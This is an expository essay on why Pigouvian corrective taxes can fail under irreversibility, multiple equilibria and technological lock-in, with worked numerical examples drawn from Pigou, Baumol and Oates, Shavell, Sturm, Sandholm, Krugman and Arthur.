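# Irreversibility, Lock-in and Multiple Equilibria as Limits on Corrective Taxes

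## How a corrective tax works and what it assumes

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge on an activity that harms people who have no say in it. It is named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959). Common examples are charges on factory smoke, waste poured into rivers and motor fuel. The tax raises the cost of each unit of the activity by the value of the harm that one more unit does, and leaves each firm or household to decide how much of the activity is still worth the price. It suits harms that grow steadily and that an authority can measure and respond to as it learns. It works less well when harm comes all at once or cannot be undone, as may happen in a climate, in an industry that has settled on one technology, or in a race to build advanced AI.

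### Private and social product

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920, with a fourth edition in 1932), began with two measures of what an additional unit of resources yields. The marginal private net product is the part that goes to the investor. The marginal social net product is the total yield, including gains and losses to everyone else. People who follow their own interest move resources until the marginal private net product is the same in every use. This equalises the marginal social net product only if the two coincide, and where they diverge a country produces less value than it could.

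Pigou gave everyday examples of what economists now call externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. Factory smoke damages a town's buildings and vegetables and makes residents spend more on washing and artificial light, but none of this appears in the factory's accounts. A landowner preserves game, and rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. Other examples are benefits, such as when ships steer by a lighthouse without paying a toll, or when scientific research leads to discoveries for which the researcher cannot charge anyone.

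A corrective tax is not meant to cover every loss to other people. When railways took traffic from the canals, the canal owners lost money, but Pigou denied that this was a social cost of the railway, because customers gained the same amount through lower prices.

A contract between buyer and seller cannot remove an externality, since the people who bear it are not parties to the contract. They might still bargain with the polluter. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) accepts that this can work in small groups but considers it hopeless for the smog of a whole metropolitan area. Pigou looked to the state for a remedy and considered "bounties and taxes" its most obvious tools.

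The label "Pigouvian" oversimplifies the history of corrective taxes. Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, found that economists paid almost no attention to Pigou's examples of smoke and lighthouses for three decades, and that the modern concept took shape in the welfare theory of the 1950s. Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, showed that the economists who first drew up detailed plans for pricing pollution, in the 1960s, spoke of "effluent charges" and seldom cited Pigou; the Pigouvian label spread only in the 1970s. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou’s Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, go further and deny that Pigou advocated such taxes at all. On their reading, he analysed them case by case and qualified every judgement with conditions about the data, the officials and the circumstances of the day. Textbook accounts tend to omit these conditions, even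 though they matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a town's factories together make x units of a good. One more unit is worth 100 − x to its buyer and costs the factories 20 to make. Its smoke does harm worth x/3 to the neighbours, and the harm per unit grows as the air gets dirtier. This x/3 is the marginal external damage, which is the harm to others from one more unit of an activity, measured at the activity's current level.

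With no tax, the factories expand until buyers will pay no more than the 20 that a unit costs. That happens where 100 − x = 20, at an output of 80. The last unit is then worth 20 to its buyer, costs 20 to make and does 26.7 of damage to people outside the sale. The town as a whole would do better to stop where the benefit of one more unit just covers both costs:

100 − x = 20 + x/3, which gives x = 60.

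At 60 units the marginal external damage is 60/3 = 20. A tax of 20 per unit raises the factories' cost per unit to 40, and the market now produces 60 units without further regulation. The town's net gain, which is benefits less private costs and damage, rises from about 2,133 to 2,400. This excludes the tax itself because it only transfers money.

In general terms, let B(x) be the benefit of an activity, C(x) its private cost and D(x) the damage to others, and let a prime mark the change that one more unit brings. The Pigouvian tax is

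t* = D′(x*), where x* is the output at which B′(x*) = C′(x*) + D′(x*).

The correct tax equals marginal external damage at the best level of output, which may be quite different from the damage at the present level. In an example from Baumol and Oates, a factory's smoke now does 50 cents' worth of harm per unit of output, but would do only 20 cents' worth once the factory had fitted the right equipment and made its other adjustments. The right tax is therefore 20 cents per unit, and a tax of 50 cents would cut output too far.

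### Correction by feedback

The regulator in the town can set each period's tax at the damage observed in the period before. This requires no knowledge of demand or production costs, and it avoids the apparent need to know the damage in a state of affairs that nobody has yet seen.

| Period | Tax | Output | Damage from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 17.8 |
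| 3 | 17.8 | 62.2 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 59.3 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 60.2 | 20.1 |

The first tax is too high, as Baumol and Oates would predict, and output falls below 60. The next is too low, and output rises above 60. The errors keep alternating in this way, but each is a third the size of the one before, so output converges on 60. The town's loss grows with the square of the distance from 60, so the first correction alone secures eight-ninths of the possible gain.

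Baumol and Oates warned that even in theory convergence can fail. If marginal damage in the example were 2x, the best output would be about 26.7. A regulator following the same rule would observe marginal damage of 160 at the start and set a tax that shuts the factories. It would then observe no damage and remove the tax, which would return output to 80. The rule works when damage per unit changes more slowly with output than net benefit per unit does. When damage changes faster, the regulator can still reach the best output by moving the tax only halfway towards the latest damage figure each time. Output then runs 80, 0, 40, 20, 30, 25 and settles. Smaller adjustments can therefore often fix the instability, provided there is enough time and the early swings do no lasting harm.

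Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, emphasize this capacity to learn. When the state sets a price on pollution, firms' responses give it information about their costs, so it can adjust the rate each period and should soon have it close to marginal harm. It learns nothing about those costs when firms comply with a fixed quantity. With a single polluter, the state doesn't need repeated adjustments. It can announce a schedule that taxes each further unit at the harm that unit causes, and the firm, which knows its own costs, will find the best output at once. Kaplow and Shavell caution that when there are few firms, a firm that knows its conduct today will affect its tax tomorrow may behave strategically.

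Measurement is the harder problem. Baumol and Oates thought the trouble with Pigou's cure was that "we do not know how to determine the dosages". Too many activities affect too many people, much of the damage is to health or to the look of a place, and they did not think it plausible to recalculate all this periodically. They proposed that the community instead choose a standard, such as an oxygen level for a river, and raise the tax until the river meets it. The standard would be somewhat arbitrary, but the tax would still achieve it at the lowest cost, because every polluter cuts back until a further cut would cost more than the tax.

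Kaplow and Shavell reply that a state that does not know the harm should still tax it, at its expected value. If the smoke in the town is equally likely to do damage of x/6 or x/2 per unit, the expected damage is again x/3 per unit and output goes to 60. With full knowledge the town would have chosen about 69 in the mild case and 53 in the severe one, so the tax leads to the wrong output either way. But no other policy that a state with the same information could use does better on average, so long as harm is unrelated to the cost of avoiding it. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the state can put sensible odds on the possible harms, which is close to what Baumol and Oates doubted.

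### Equilibrium and marginal remedies

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Without the tax, the town is in equilibrium at an output of 80. A factory that made one more unit would sell it for less than it cost to make, and a factory that made one fewer would lose a sale that covers its cost. The tax moves the equilibrium to 60. This equilibrium is stable, meaning that the economy returns to it after a small disturbance. If output fell to 55, one more unit would sell for 45 and cost 40 including the tax, so factories would increase production.

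A Pigouvian tax is a marginal remedy, meaning that it makes a small adjustment to incentives around the present state. The regulator considers only the effect of one more unit under current conditions, corrects for it, and repeats the process. This is enough in the town, because every step from 80 towards 60 is an improvement and no other outcome is better than 60. A change large enough to move an economy from one equilibrium to another is a different kind of intervention, and the tax formula does not show when to attempt it.

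### What the example took for granted

The town behaved well because its numbers had six convenient properties. Each of them can fail.

1. Damage rises smoothly with output. If it leaps at some threshold, the damage just short of the threshold gives no sign of the leap, and a tax at that rate is far too low.
2. There is one optimum. If there are several, small corrections can bring the economy to rest on what Pigou pictured as a hilltop lower than the highest one.
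3. Somebody observes the harm, and soon. If it shows only after decades, the regulator goes on setting a tax of zero while output stays at 80.
4. Mistakes are reversible. If they are not, the harm done in the first period remains, however neatly output approaches 60 afterwards.
5. The payer is solvent. If a firm owes more than it owns, the excess costs it nothing and so deters it from nothing.
6. The authority reaches everyone who acts. If some producers lie outside its jurisdiction, they pay no tax and may take over the sales that the others give up.

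The tax's defenders already know about these problems. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that there can be several optima when harm does not rise steadily with each unit, and call this a "familiar complication." A footnote may be enough for pollution from many chimneys. Pigou did not think that taxes and bounties were always sufficient. He thought that builders each minding a single plot would not produce a well-planned town, whatever the tax rates, and wanted "an authority of wider reach" to control building directly.

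### Taxing before harm and paying after it

A tax is due whether or not harm has occurred yet. Under liability, the injurer pays nothing in advance and compensates victims for the harm that actually happens. To tax oil tankers correctly, the state must therefore estimate each ship's risk of a spill, whereas a court holding an owner liable only has to measure the harm after a spill.

Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, models the choice between the two. Some injurers are more dangerous than others, but the state cannot tell which, so it must tax them all at the same rate, which should equal the average expected harm. Liability varies with the danger each injurer poses, but victims do not always sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source, which weakens injurers' incentive to reduce harm.

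In a simple example of the trade-off, two shipping firms each gain 80 − x from one more voyage, where x is the firm's number of voyages. A voyage by the careful firm does expected harm of 10, and one by the reckless firm 30, so their ideal numbers of voyages are 70 and 50. A uniform tax of 20 leads both to make 60, too few for the careful firm and too many for the reckless one, at a total loss of 100. Under liability with an even chance of a suit, the firms expect to pay 5 and 15 per voyage and choose 75 and 65, and the loss is 125. Liability does better than the tax once the chance of a suit passes about 55 per cent. Combining the two does better still. With the chance of a suit still even, liability for the full harm plus a tax of 10 leads the firms to choose 65 and 55, and the loss falls to 25. Shavell proves the general result that injurers who lose in court should pay for the whole harm,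 and the tax should only make up for the harm that goes unpaid because some injurers escape suit.

The case for liability is stronger when tanker owners can take precautions against spills. An owner who may have to pay for a spill has a reason to pay for a trained crew, a sonar system or a pilot boat. A tax per barrel carried does not provide that reason on its own, because it is the same with or without these precautions.

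Shavell conjectures that taxes work best against pollution of the air and of large bodies of water, where a unit of pollutant does much the same harm whoever releases it and victims can rarely prove who did. He conjectures that liability works best against most other harms, from oil spills to crane accidents. This roughly matches practice, since corrective taxes have been little used outside pollution, as Shavell (2011) observed in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem*. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, had earlier compared liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. He named four factors that determine whether to act before harm or after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The injurer's ability to pay matters more for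 liability than for a tax, because a firm can often afford a yearly charge for a risk of ruinous damage but could never pay for the damage itself.

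## When a correct tax leaves an economy in the worse equilibrium

The regulator in the factory town could find the best output by small steps because every improving step led towards the same output. Pigou knew that an economy may have more than one equilibrium. He pointed out that equalising marginal social net products determines a single arrangement of resources only if extra resources in a use always yield less than the ones before them. He described two cases in which they may yield more. A growing industry may organise itself better, so that its costs fall. And people who consume more of something may acquire a lasting taste for it, as with music and tobacco. Marginal products may then be equal across uses both when the industry is small and when it is large.

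Pigou called each arrangement that equalises marginal products a relative maximum, like the top of one hill among several of different heights. He added that a point near the top of the highest hill may lie above every other summit. An economy with plainly unequal marginal products can therefore be richer than one in which taxes have equalised them.

The state might therefore still have reason to intervene after correcting every divergence between private and social product. A temporary bounty could "jerk the industrial system out of its present poise" and let it settle on the highest hill. Pigou saw this as the sound part of the case for protecting infant industries, which are new industries that cannot yet compete with established foreign ones. He thought the argument valid if the government chose the right industries, protected them by the right amount and withdrew the protection at the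 right time. A permanent bounty could also hold the economy on the slope of a higher hill, though he considered the necessary conditions somewhat special. A government attempting either policy, unlike the town's regulator, has to know something about a state of the economy that it has never observed.

### How harm creates a second peak

Pigou's extra hills came from economies of scale and changing tastes. Harmful externalities can also create them, by making the set of production possibilities nonconvex. A set is convex if any mixture of two feasible combinations of goods is also feasible. Ericson and Kung (2012), in *Fundamental Non-Convexity and Externalities*, recall William Baumol's 1972 example of a laundry next to a steel mill.

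Suppose ten workers can each make one ton of steel or wash one load of laundry. If the two trades did not affect each other, five workers in each would produce five tons and five loads, exactly halfway between all steel and all laundry. Now suppose the smoke from each steelworker's output spoils a tenth of the washing. Five workers in each trade still make five tons, but only 2.5 clean loads. The extremes lose nothing, since a town that makes only steel has no washing to spoil and a town that only washes has no smoke. The even split therefore falls short of the halfway point between them, which makes the set of possible outputs nonconvex. Weaker smoke would shrink the shortfall but not remove it. This is why *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (Baumol and Oates, 2012) can say that where returns to scale are constant everywhere, any harmful externality, "however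 minor", can produce a nonconvexity. In other economies, the harm has to be strong enough to produce one.

Suppose a ton of steel is worth 1 and a clean load of laundry is worth 1.2. The town produces 12 if all ten workers do laundry and 10 if they all make steel. But the first worker to leave the steel mill gives up a whole ton and gets only a tenth of a load clean, because the other nine are still making smoke. The town's output falls from 10 to 9.12, and it does not rise above 10 until nine workers have moved. A Pigouvian tax gives nobody a reason to move first. When everyone makes steel, there is no laundry to damage, so the marginal external damage of steel is zero and so is the tax.

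A tax can also keep an economy in the worse equilibrium. Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, describes a slaughterhouse that pollutes a river and a brewery downstream that needs the water. For illustration, suppose the slaughterhouse gains 10 − z from one more unit of waste when it already discharges z units, and each unit costs the brewery 6 as long as the brewery stays open. With no tax, the slaughterhouse discharges 10 units and makes a profit of 50.

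Suppose first that the brewery would make 48 in clean water and closes once pollution reaches 8 units. A regulator who arrives when the river is at 10 finds no damage, because the brewery has already closed, and sets no tax. Cutting the waste to 9 or 8 units would cost the slaughterhouse money and do the brewery no good. Yet at 4 units the slaughterhouse would make 32 and the brewery 24, or 56 between them. As Mallory explains, adjustment by small steps never begins from full pollution, so society has to make a large cut all at once.

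Suppose the brewery would make only 30 in clean water, and that the regulator arrives while it is still open. The regulator measures damage of 6 per unit and sets a tax of 6, which holds pollution at 4 units. Together the firms make 38, but they would make 50 if the brewery closed and the slaughterhouse discharged as much as it liked. The regulator has measured the harm accurately and set the tax by the formula, yet the economy ends up at the lower peak. Baumol and Oates had this problem in mind when they warned that, under nonconvexity, prices may direct an economy away from the social optimum. They added that no tax can remove the nonconvexity, because it is a property of the technology.

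Marginal damage is the same in both rivers, at 6 per unit when waste is 4 units and zero when it is 10. The right policy depends on whether the brewery's profit in clean water is above or below 42, and measuring marginal damage does not show which.

The formula t* = D′(x*) still holds for the river with the more profitable brewery. Marginal damage at the best level of pollution is 6, and a tax of 6 would bring the slaughterhouse down from 10 units to 4 at once, after which the brewery could reopen. But the regulator cannot discover this rate by observing current conditions. Baumol and Oates said in a footnote to their 1971 paper on standards that a community could approach Pigou's ideal by revising its standards step by step, "at least if the optimal solution were unique".

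### How much the problem matters in practice

Economists have argued about this since Baumol raised it in 1964, mostly over how much it matters in practice. Mallory quotes a survey by Paul Burrows (1986), who doubted that external costs generally produce nonconvexities that matter and observed that even a local optimum may be much better than no policy. That is a fair point about many polluted places, but it does not apply to the river at 10 units, where the local optimum is the same as the state without any policy.

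Mallory replied to Burrows with a case from Quebec. In the 1960s operators dug lagoons for liquid toxic waste in sandy soil at Ville Mercier, in a rich farming area near Montreal. An incinerator replaced the lagoons in 1972, but the waste had already seeped into the ground. In 1982 the province's environment ministry banned many farms in six municipalities and a very large cannery from drawing the groundwater. They had been able to use it until contamination reached a certain level, and then they lost the supply altogether. Since drinking, fishing and food processing each have their own limit for each contaminant, Mallory concluded that there are probably a great many such cutoffs.

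The case is good evidence that damage can jump, but weaker evidence of two separate optima, because their existence also depends on what control would have cost at each level of pollution, and Mallory gives no figures for this. Mallory advised using a rough estimate of total costs and benefits to choose the right region, and taxes to make finer adjustments within it.

The possibility that the brewery will close also creates a problem for a market in pollution rights, the alternative to a tax. Suppose the brewery owned the right to clean water and could sell permits to pollute it. At any price above zero, it would do best to close and offer an unlimited number of permits, since more waste could do it no further harm. At a price of zero, it would offer none. No price would therefore make the supply of permits equal the slaughterhouse's demand. David Starrett identified this problem in 1972.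 Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, attributed it to the market structure Starrett had assumed, not to externalities as such. Ericson and Kung accept that capping the number of pollution rights solves the problem of unlimited offers, but say that the nonconvexity in Baumol's example remains.

Papandreou (2000), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, goes further and denies that harmful externalities have any special connection with nonconvexity. Papandreou argues that Baumol and Bradford's 1972 claim that intense harm makes production possibilities nonconvex relies on a notion of intensity that would make ordinary production sets nonconvex too. This objection concerns the source of nonconvexity, so the regulator at the river still faces two peaks. If the objection is right, multiple peaks may occur in more places than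 economists had thought.

Nonconvexity also does not mean that markets must break down. Ericson and Kung prove that a competitive equilibrium exists without aggregate convexity, provided that each firm's and each consumer's choices are convex in their own activities. But the proof concerns only whether an equilibrium exists, not whether that equilibrium is a good one, and the all-steel town is also in equilibrium.

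### A subsidy of zero where nobody has moved

In the river example, a single firm decided how much to pollute, so a tax at the right rate was sure to change its decision. The problem is harder when many people choose and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. They may then be in a coordination failure, an equilibrium worse for everyone than another available one.

Sturm (2023), in *How to Fix a Coordination Failure*, gives an example with two households, each working in either a traditional or an industrial sector. A traditional worker produces A, whatever the other household does. An industrial worker produces L^α, where L is the number of industrial workers and α measures how much they gain from one another's presence. Let A = 1.5 and α = 1.

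| Where the households work | Total output |
|---|---|
| Both traditional | 3 |
| One in each sector | 2.5 |
| Both industrial | 4 |

Industrial workers make one another more productive, so the correct Pigouvian policy is a subsidy of αL^α per worker, the marginal value of the productivity each worker adds to the sector. When both households work in industry, the subsidy is 2. Each household earns a wage of 2 and takes home 4 including the subsidy, and neither wants to leave.

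When both households are in the traditional sector, L is zero and so is the subsidy. The industrial wage is also zero, because the sector has no one in it to make a newcomer productive. Each household compares 0 with 1.5 and stays where it is. Sturm assumes that households take wages as given, and so ignore that moving would raise industrial productivity from 0 to 1. The result holds without this assumption, because a household that moved alone would produce only 1 and would benefit nobody else.

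The government could instead offer the subsidy of 2 in advance to anyone who enters industry. That would work with these numbers, because even someone who earned no wage in industry would receive 2, more than the 1.5 from traditional work. But it doesn't work in general. If α is 0.5 and A is 1.2, the two households would together produce about 2.83 in industry and 2.4 in the traditional sector, so industry is still better. The correct subsidy in the better equilibrium is now about 0.71. A household that takes wages as given would receive only that 0.71 if it entered the empty industry, less than the 1.2 it earns now, so it stays where it is. The worse equilibrium therefore survives even when the government offers the correct subsidy for the better one.

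Sturm proves that the example reflects a general pattern. Pigouvian taxes and subsidies can support the best allocation, and any policy that achieves it must give people the same incentives, at least close to that allocation. But under fairly mild conditions they can also support every local optimum, meaning every state that no small change would improve. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, had similarly observed that the prices that make efficient behaviour an equilibrium often create other equilibria too, and are almost certain to do so when the externalities are positive. Sturm's remedy is to also pay people for how their choices affect what others choose later.

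### Two games and one tax

The same difference appears in two games between a pair of firms developing a new product. Each firm can be cautious and test the product fully, or rush it to market. The table shows one firm's payoff for each choice the other might make, and the last row shows the harm its rushing does to the other firm.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: other is cautious | Prisoner's dilemma: other rushes | Assurance game: other is cautious | Assurance game: other rushes |
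|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from caution | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff from rushing | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm from rushing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 1 by rushing, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Rushing always reduces the other firm's payoff by 3, from 3 to 0 if that firm is cautious and from 4 to 1 if it is rushing. A regulator who measures the harm while both firms are rushing therefore finds the right figure. With a tax of 3, a firm that rushes gets 1 against a cautious rival and −2 against a rushing one, while a cautious firm gets 3 and 0. Caution is now better in both cases, so the equilibrium in which both firms rush disappears. Any tax above 1 would have been enough.

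In the assurance game, each of two firms does best by doing what the other does. If both are cautious, each gets 4, and a firm that switched to rushing would get 3. If both rush, each gets 3, and a firm that switched to caution would get 0, so both outcomes are equilibria. When both firms are rushing, neither harms the other, because a firm that rushes gets 3 whatever the other does. The Pigouvian tax in that state is therefore zero, and the firms keep rushing.

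The harm from rushing is 4, measured where both firms are cautious. A standing tax of 4, which applies whatever the firms are doing, lowers the payoff from rushing to −1 when the rival also rushes. Even a firm that expects its rival to rush then prefers caution, which yields at least 0. Any standing tax above 3 removes the bad equilibrium this way, provided the firms believe the authority would collect it. Nobody then pays the tax, because nobody rushes.

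A standing tax of 2 would leave mutual rushing as an equilibrium, and if the firms stayed there, each would pay 2 and behave as before. In the assurance game, a tax below 3 may therefore only transfer money from the firms to the government, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a tax slightly below the harm still does all the good a tax can do. Researchers disagree about which game better describes competition to build advanced AI.

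### What selects an equilibrium

If both outcomes of the assurance game are equilibria, an outcome's own payoffs can't explain why it occurs instead of the other. An obvious candidate is payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone. By that criterion, both firms would be cautious and there would be nothing to correct.

But caution is risky. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten supplement payoff dominance with a second criterion, risk dominance, which takes account of what each player stands to lose if the other does something unexpected. Suppose a firm thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p. Caution then has an average payoff of 4p and rushing has a payoff of 3, so the firm should be cautious only if p is above three-quarters. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets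 p at one-half, should rush. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player would choose at even odds. Here that is mutual rushing, although mutual caution has a higher payoff. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria conflict, but Harsanyi later abandoned that priority.

A standing tax of t changes this calculation even when it is too small to remove an equilibrium. Rushing now yields 3 − t, so caution is better if p is above (3 − t)/4. Once the tax exceeds 1, this threshold falls below one-half and mutual caution becomes risk-dominant. If firms choose as risk dominance predicts, a tax just over 1 is enough to produce mutual caution, but only a tax above 3 can guarantee it.

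Sandholm found another way out of the worse equilibrium, using a tax based only on the harm people are currently doing. In this model, players reconsider their choices one at a time. They usually pick the option with the highest payoff but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. The planner charges each player for the harm their current choice does to the others, so a player's private gain from any switch equals the change in everyone's total payoff. Sandholm proves that, if mistakes are rare enough, the players will spend nearly all their time in the efficient state in the long run, wherever they began. The planner does not need to know in advance which state is efficient.

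The assurance game shows how this can happen even though the charge is zero in the bad equilibrium. Without the charge, a firm that mistakenly rushes while its rival is cautious loses 1, and a firm that is mistakenly cautious while its rival rushes loses 3. Mistakes therefore move the firms out of the good equilibrium more often than out of the bad one. The charge for current harm raises the first loss to 5, because the firm must now also pay 4, and leaves the second at 3. In Sandholm's model, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures how error-prone the players are. If η is 0.5, then without the charge the firms spend about 98 per cent of the time rushing together, and with it they spend about 98 per cent of the time being cautious together.

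The weakness of this result is that firms can take a long time to leave mutual rushing. With η still at 0.5, a firm that reconsiders while both are rushing chooses caution by mistake about once in 400 times. About half the time, it then goes back to rushing before its rival has followed. If each firm reconsiders once a month, the switch to mutual caution takes more than thirty years on average. When there are many firms, several may have to make the same mistake at nearly the same time, and the switch can take far longer. Bandhu and Lahkar (2021), in *Implementation in Large Population Games with Multiple Equilibria*, cite this slowness as a reason to doubt whether such long-run results explain much about real economies.

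If mistakes are too rare to matter, the starting point determines which equilibrium the economy reaches. Bandhu and Lahkar study a large population in which each person gains more from making an effort when others do too, as may happen with education or the adoption of a technology. The planner pays people for the benefit that their effort currently brings to others. When nobody makes any effort, this payment is zero, and the population stays at zero effort and returns to it after a small disturbance.

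The assurance game has the same property when many firms play it. Suppose the payoff to caution is 4 times the share of firms that are cautious, and the payoff to rushing is still 3. If more than three-quarters of the firms are cautious, the rest gain by joining them, and the share rises to 100 per cent. If fewer are, the cautious firms switch to rushing, and the share falls to zero. *Externalities*, a chapter in a textbook by Hindriks and Myles, describes the same pattern in the choice between two keyboard layouts. Everyone uses the same layout in each of two equilibria, and between them is a mixture that any small deviation upsets.

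A tax set at current harm helps in this case, but only from some starting points. It lowers the critical share of cautious firms from three-quarters to three-eighths. If half the firms are cautious, the industry would slide into widespread rushing without the tax but recover with it. If only a quarter are cautious, it would slide even with the tax, which would shrink towards zero as fewer cautious firms were left to harm.

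The starting point matters less if people look ahead. Paul Krugman's "History versus Expectations" (1991) models workers choosing between two sectors, the second of which pays better the more workers it has. Moving takes time and costs money, so workers consider future wages as well as current ones. If they all expect the second sector to grow, some will move there while its wages are still lower, which makes the expectation come true. A shared expectation that it will shrink also comes true.

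Krugman found that expectations can override history only if

r² < 4βγ,

where r is the interest rate, β is how strongly the relative wage rises with the size of the growing sector, and γ is how quickly workers move in response to a given gain. A high interest rate makes future wages count for little. If workers move slowly, the sector takes so long to grow that early movers wait years for their reward, and if β is small the reward is hardly worth the wait. In each of these cases the sector that starts ahead wins. Even when the condition holds, expectations decide the outcome only from starting points within a certain range around the tipping point, and beyond that range history decides again.

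If expectations determine which equilibrium the industry reaches, a government's believable promise to tax rushing may change what firms do before any of them has paid the tax. If history determines it, the tax has to stay high enough for long enough to move the industry past the critical share.

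## How increasing returns lock in a technology

An economy's starting point can decide which equilibrium it reaches, but neither the assurance game nor Krugman's model explains where that starting point comes from. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) offered an explanation for markets in which buyers choose between technologies. The order in which buyers happen to arrive can lock such a market into one technology, after which a small tax or subsidy changes nothing. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

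The argument depends on increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to each new user as more people use it. Engineers improve a design by learning from its use, as they did with supersonic aircraft, and a standard is worth more when more people share it. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites run out.

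Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they drive on both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it for safety. Nobody could have predicted which side drivers would settle on, and a chance event such as a dog running into the road might have decided it. Once everyone drives on the same side, offering individual drivers a little money to switch would achieve nothing.

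### Two technologies and a line of buyers

In the full model, a large number of buyers own outdated machines. When a buyer's machine wears out, the buyer must replace it with technology A or technology B, and keeps that choice for good. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, but each also gains from every earlier buyer who chose the same technology. The economic historian Puffert, in an encyclopedia article on path dependence, gives Arthur's model in numbers, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters:

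| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans towards A | 10 + 0.1nA | 8 + 0.1nB |
| Buyer who leans towards B | 8 + 0.1nA | 10 + 0.1nB |

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Buyers cannot wait for a technology to improve. Their payoffs depend only on past adoptions, so expectations play no part, unlike in Krugman's model. Nobody owns either technology, so no seller can cut its price to win early customers.

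An outside observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which machines will wear out. Arthur called the causes of that order "historical small events", meaning events too fine-grained for the observer's model to include. These events need not be random, but to the observer the next buyer is equally likely to be inclined toward either technology.

### Barriers that reflect and barriers that absorb

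Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. While d is near zero, each buyer follows their own preference, so each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower d by one, and d follows a random walk.

The walk changes when A gets far enough ahead. A buyer who leans towards B will nevertheless choose A if

8 + 0.1nA > 10 + 0.1nB, which means d > 20.

If A has 81 adopters and B has 60, for example, A is worth 16.1 to a buyer who leans towards B, and B is worth 16. Every later buyer then chooses A, which extends its lead. Likewise, B locks in if it gets more than 20 ahead. In general, if a buyer's own leaning is worth g and each earlier adopter adds r, the buyer switches to the other technology once it leads by more than g/r. Arthur called these two points absorbing barriers, because once the lead crosses one, it never crosses back. If A and B start level, the market takes a little over 400 buyers on average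 to lock in, and each technology is equally likely to win. If A is already 10 ahead, it wins about three times in four.

Under diminishing returns, the same barriers push the walk back, and Arthur called them reflecting barriers. Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology subtracts 0.1 from its payoff. Once A leads by more than 20, even buyers who lean towards A choose B, and the lead shrinks. The lead stays within about 20 either way, so the two shares approach one-half as the market grows. They also approach one-half under constant returns, where earlier adopters don't affect the payoff and every buyer follows their own leaning.

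The two technologies' even odds under increasing returns depend on buyers being evenly divided between them. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the formula for other cases, which comes from the gambler's ruin problem. If 55 per cent of buyers lean towards A, it wins about 98 per cent of the time. Small events therefore decide the outcome mainly when demand is almost evenly balanced.

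### Four properties of a market

Arthur used the model to test whether a market has four properties that economists often take for granted.

| Property | Definition | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | At no stage do the options in use pay either type of buyer less than the options passed over | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Predictability | The observer can make forecasts in advance that come ever closer to the true market shares | Yes | Yes | No |
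| Flexibility | From any stage onward, an arbitrarily small change in the return to one technology can affect some later choice | No | Yes | No |
| Ergodicity | Different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same market shares | Yes | Yes | No |

Under increasing returns, an observer can still predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Alfred Marshall saw in the 1890s that if several firms' costs all fall as they grow, one of them ends up with the industry, but he could say only that it would be whichever "first gets a good start".

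Flexibility is the property that matters most for corrective taxes. The regulator in the factory town relied on it, since every change in the tax changed output. The two-technology market is also flexible under diminishing returns. A small subsidy to B shifts both barriers slightly, and because the walk keeps returning to them, the subsidy keeps changing some buyers' choices. The subsidy changes the numbers of adopters but not the long-run shares.

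A small subsidy also fails under constant returns, but this is less troubling because the subsidy needed is the same for the thousandth buyer as for the first. A buyer who leans towards A gains 2 by choosing it over B, so a subsidy of 1 to B has no effect, but one slightly above 2 persuades the buyer to choose B. Under increasing returns, the subsidy needed rises with each adoption of A.

### How the necessary subsidy grows

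Suppose the market has locked in to A. A buyer who leans towards B gets 0.1d − 2 more from A than from B, and a buyer who leans towards A gets 0.1d + 2 more. A subsidy to B has to exceed these amounts to change their choices.

| A's lead | Needed to win buyers who lean towards B | Needed to win all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |

A subsidy of 1 would reopen the contest if the government introduced it when A led by 25. If the government waited until A led by 40, no buyer would ever accept the subsidy, even if it were permanent, because A's lead would only grow. A tax of 1 on A would also fail at that point because every buyer would pay it and still choose A, as could happen with a low tax in the assurance game.

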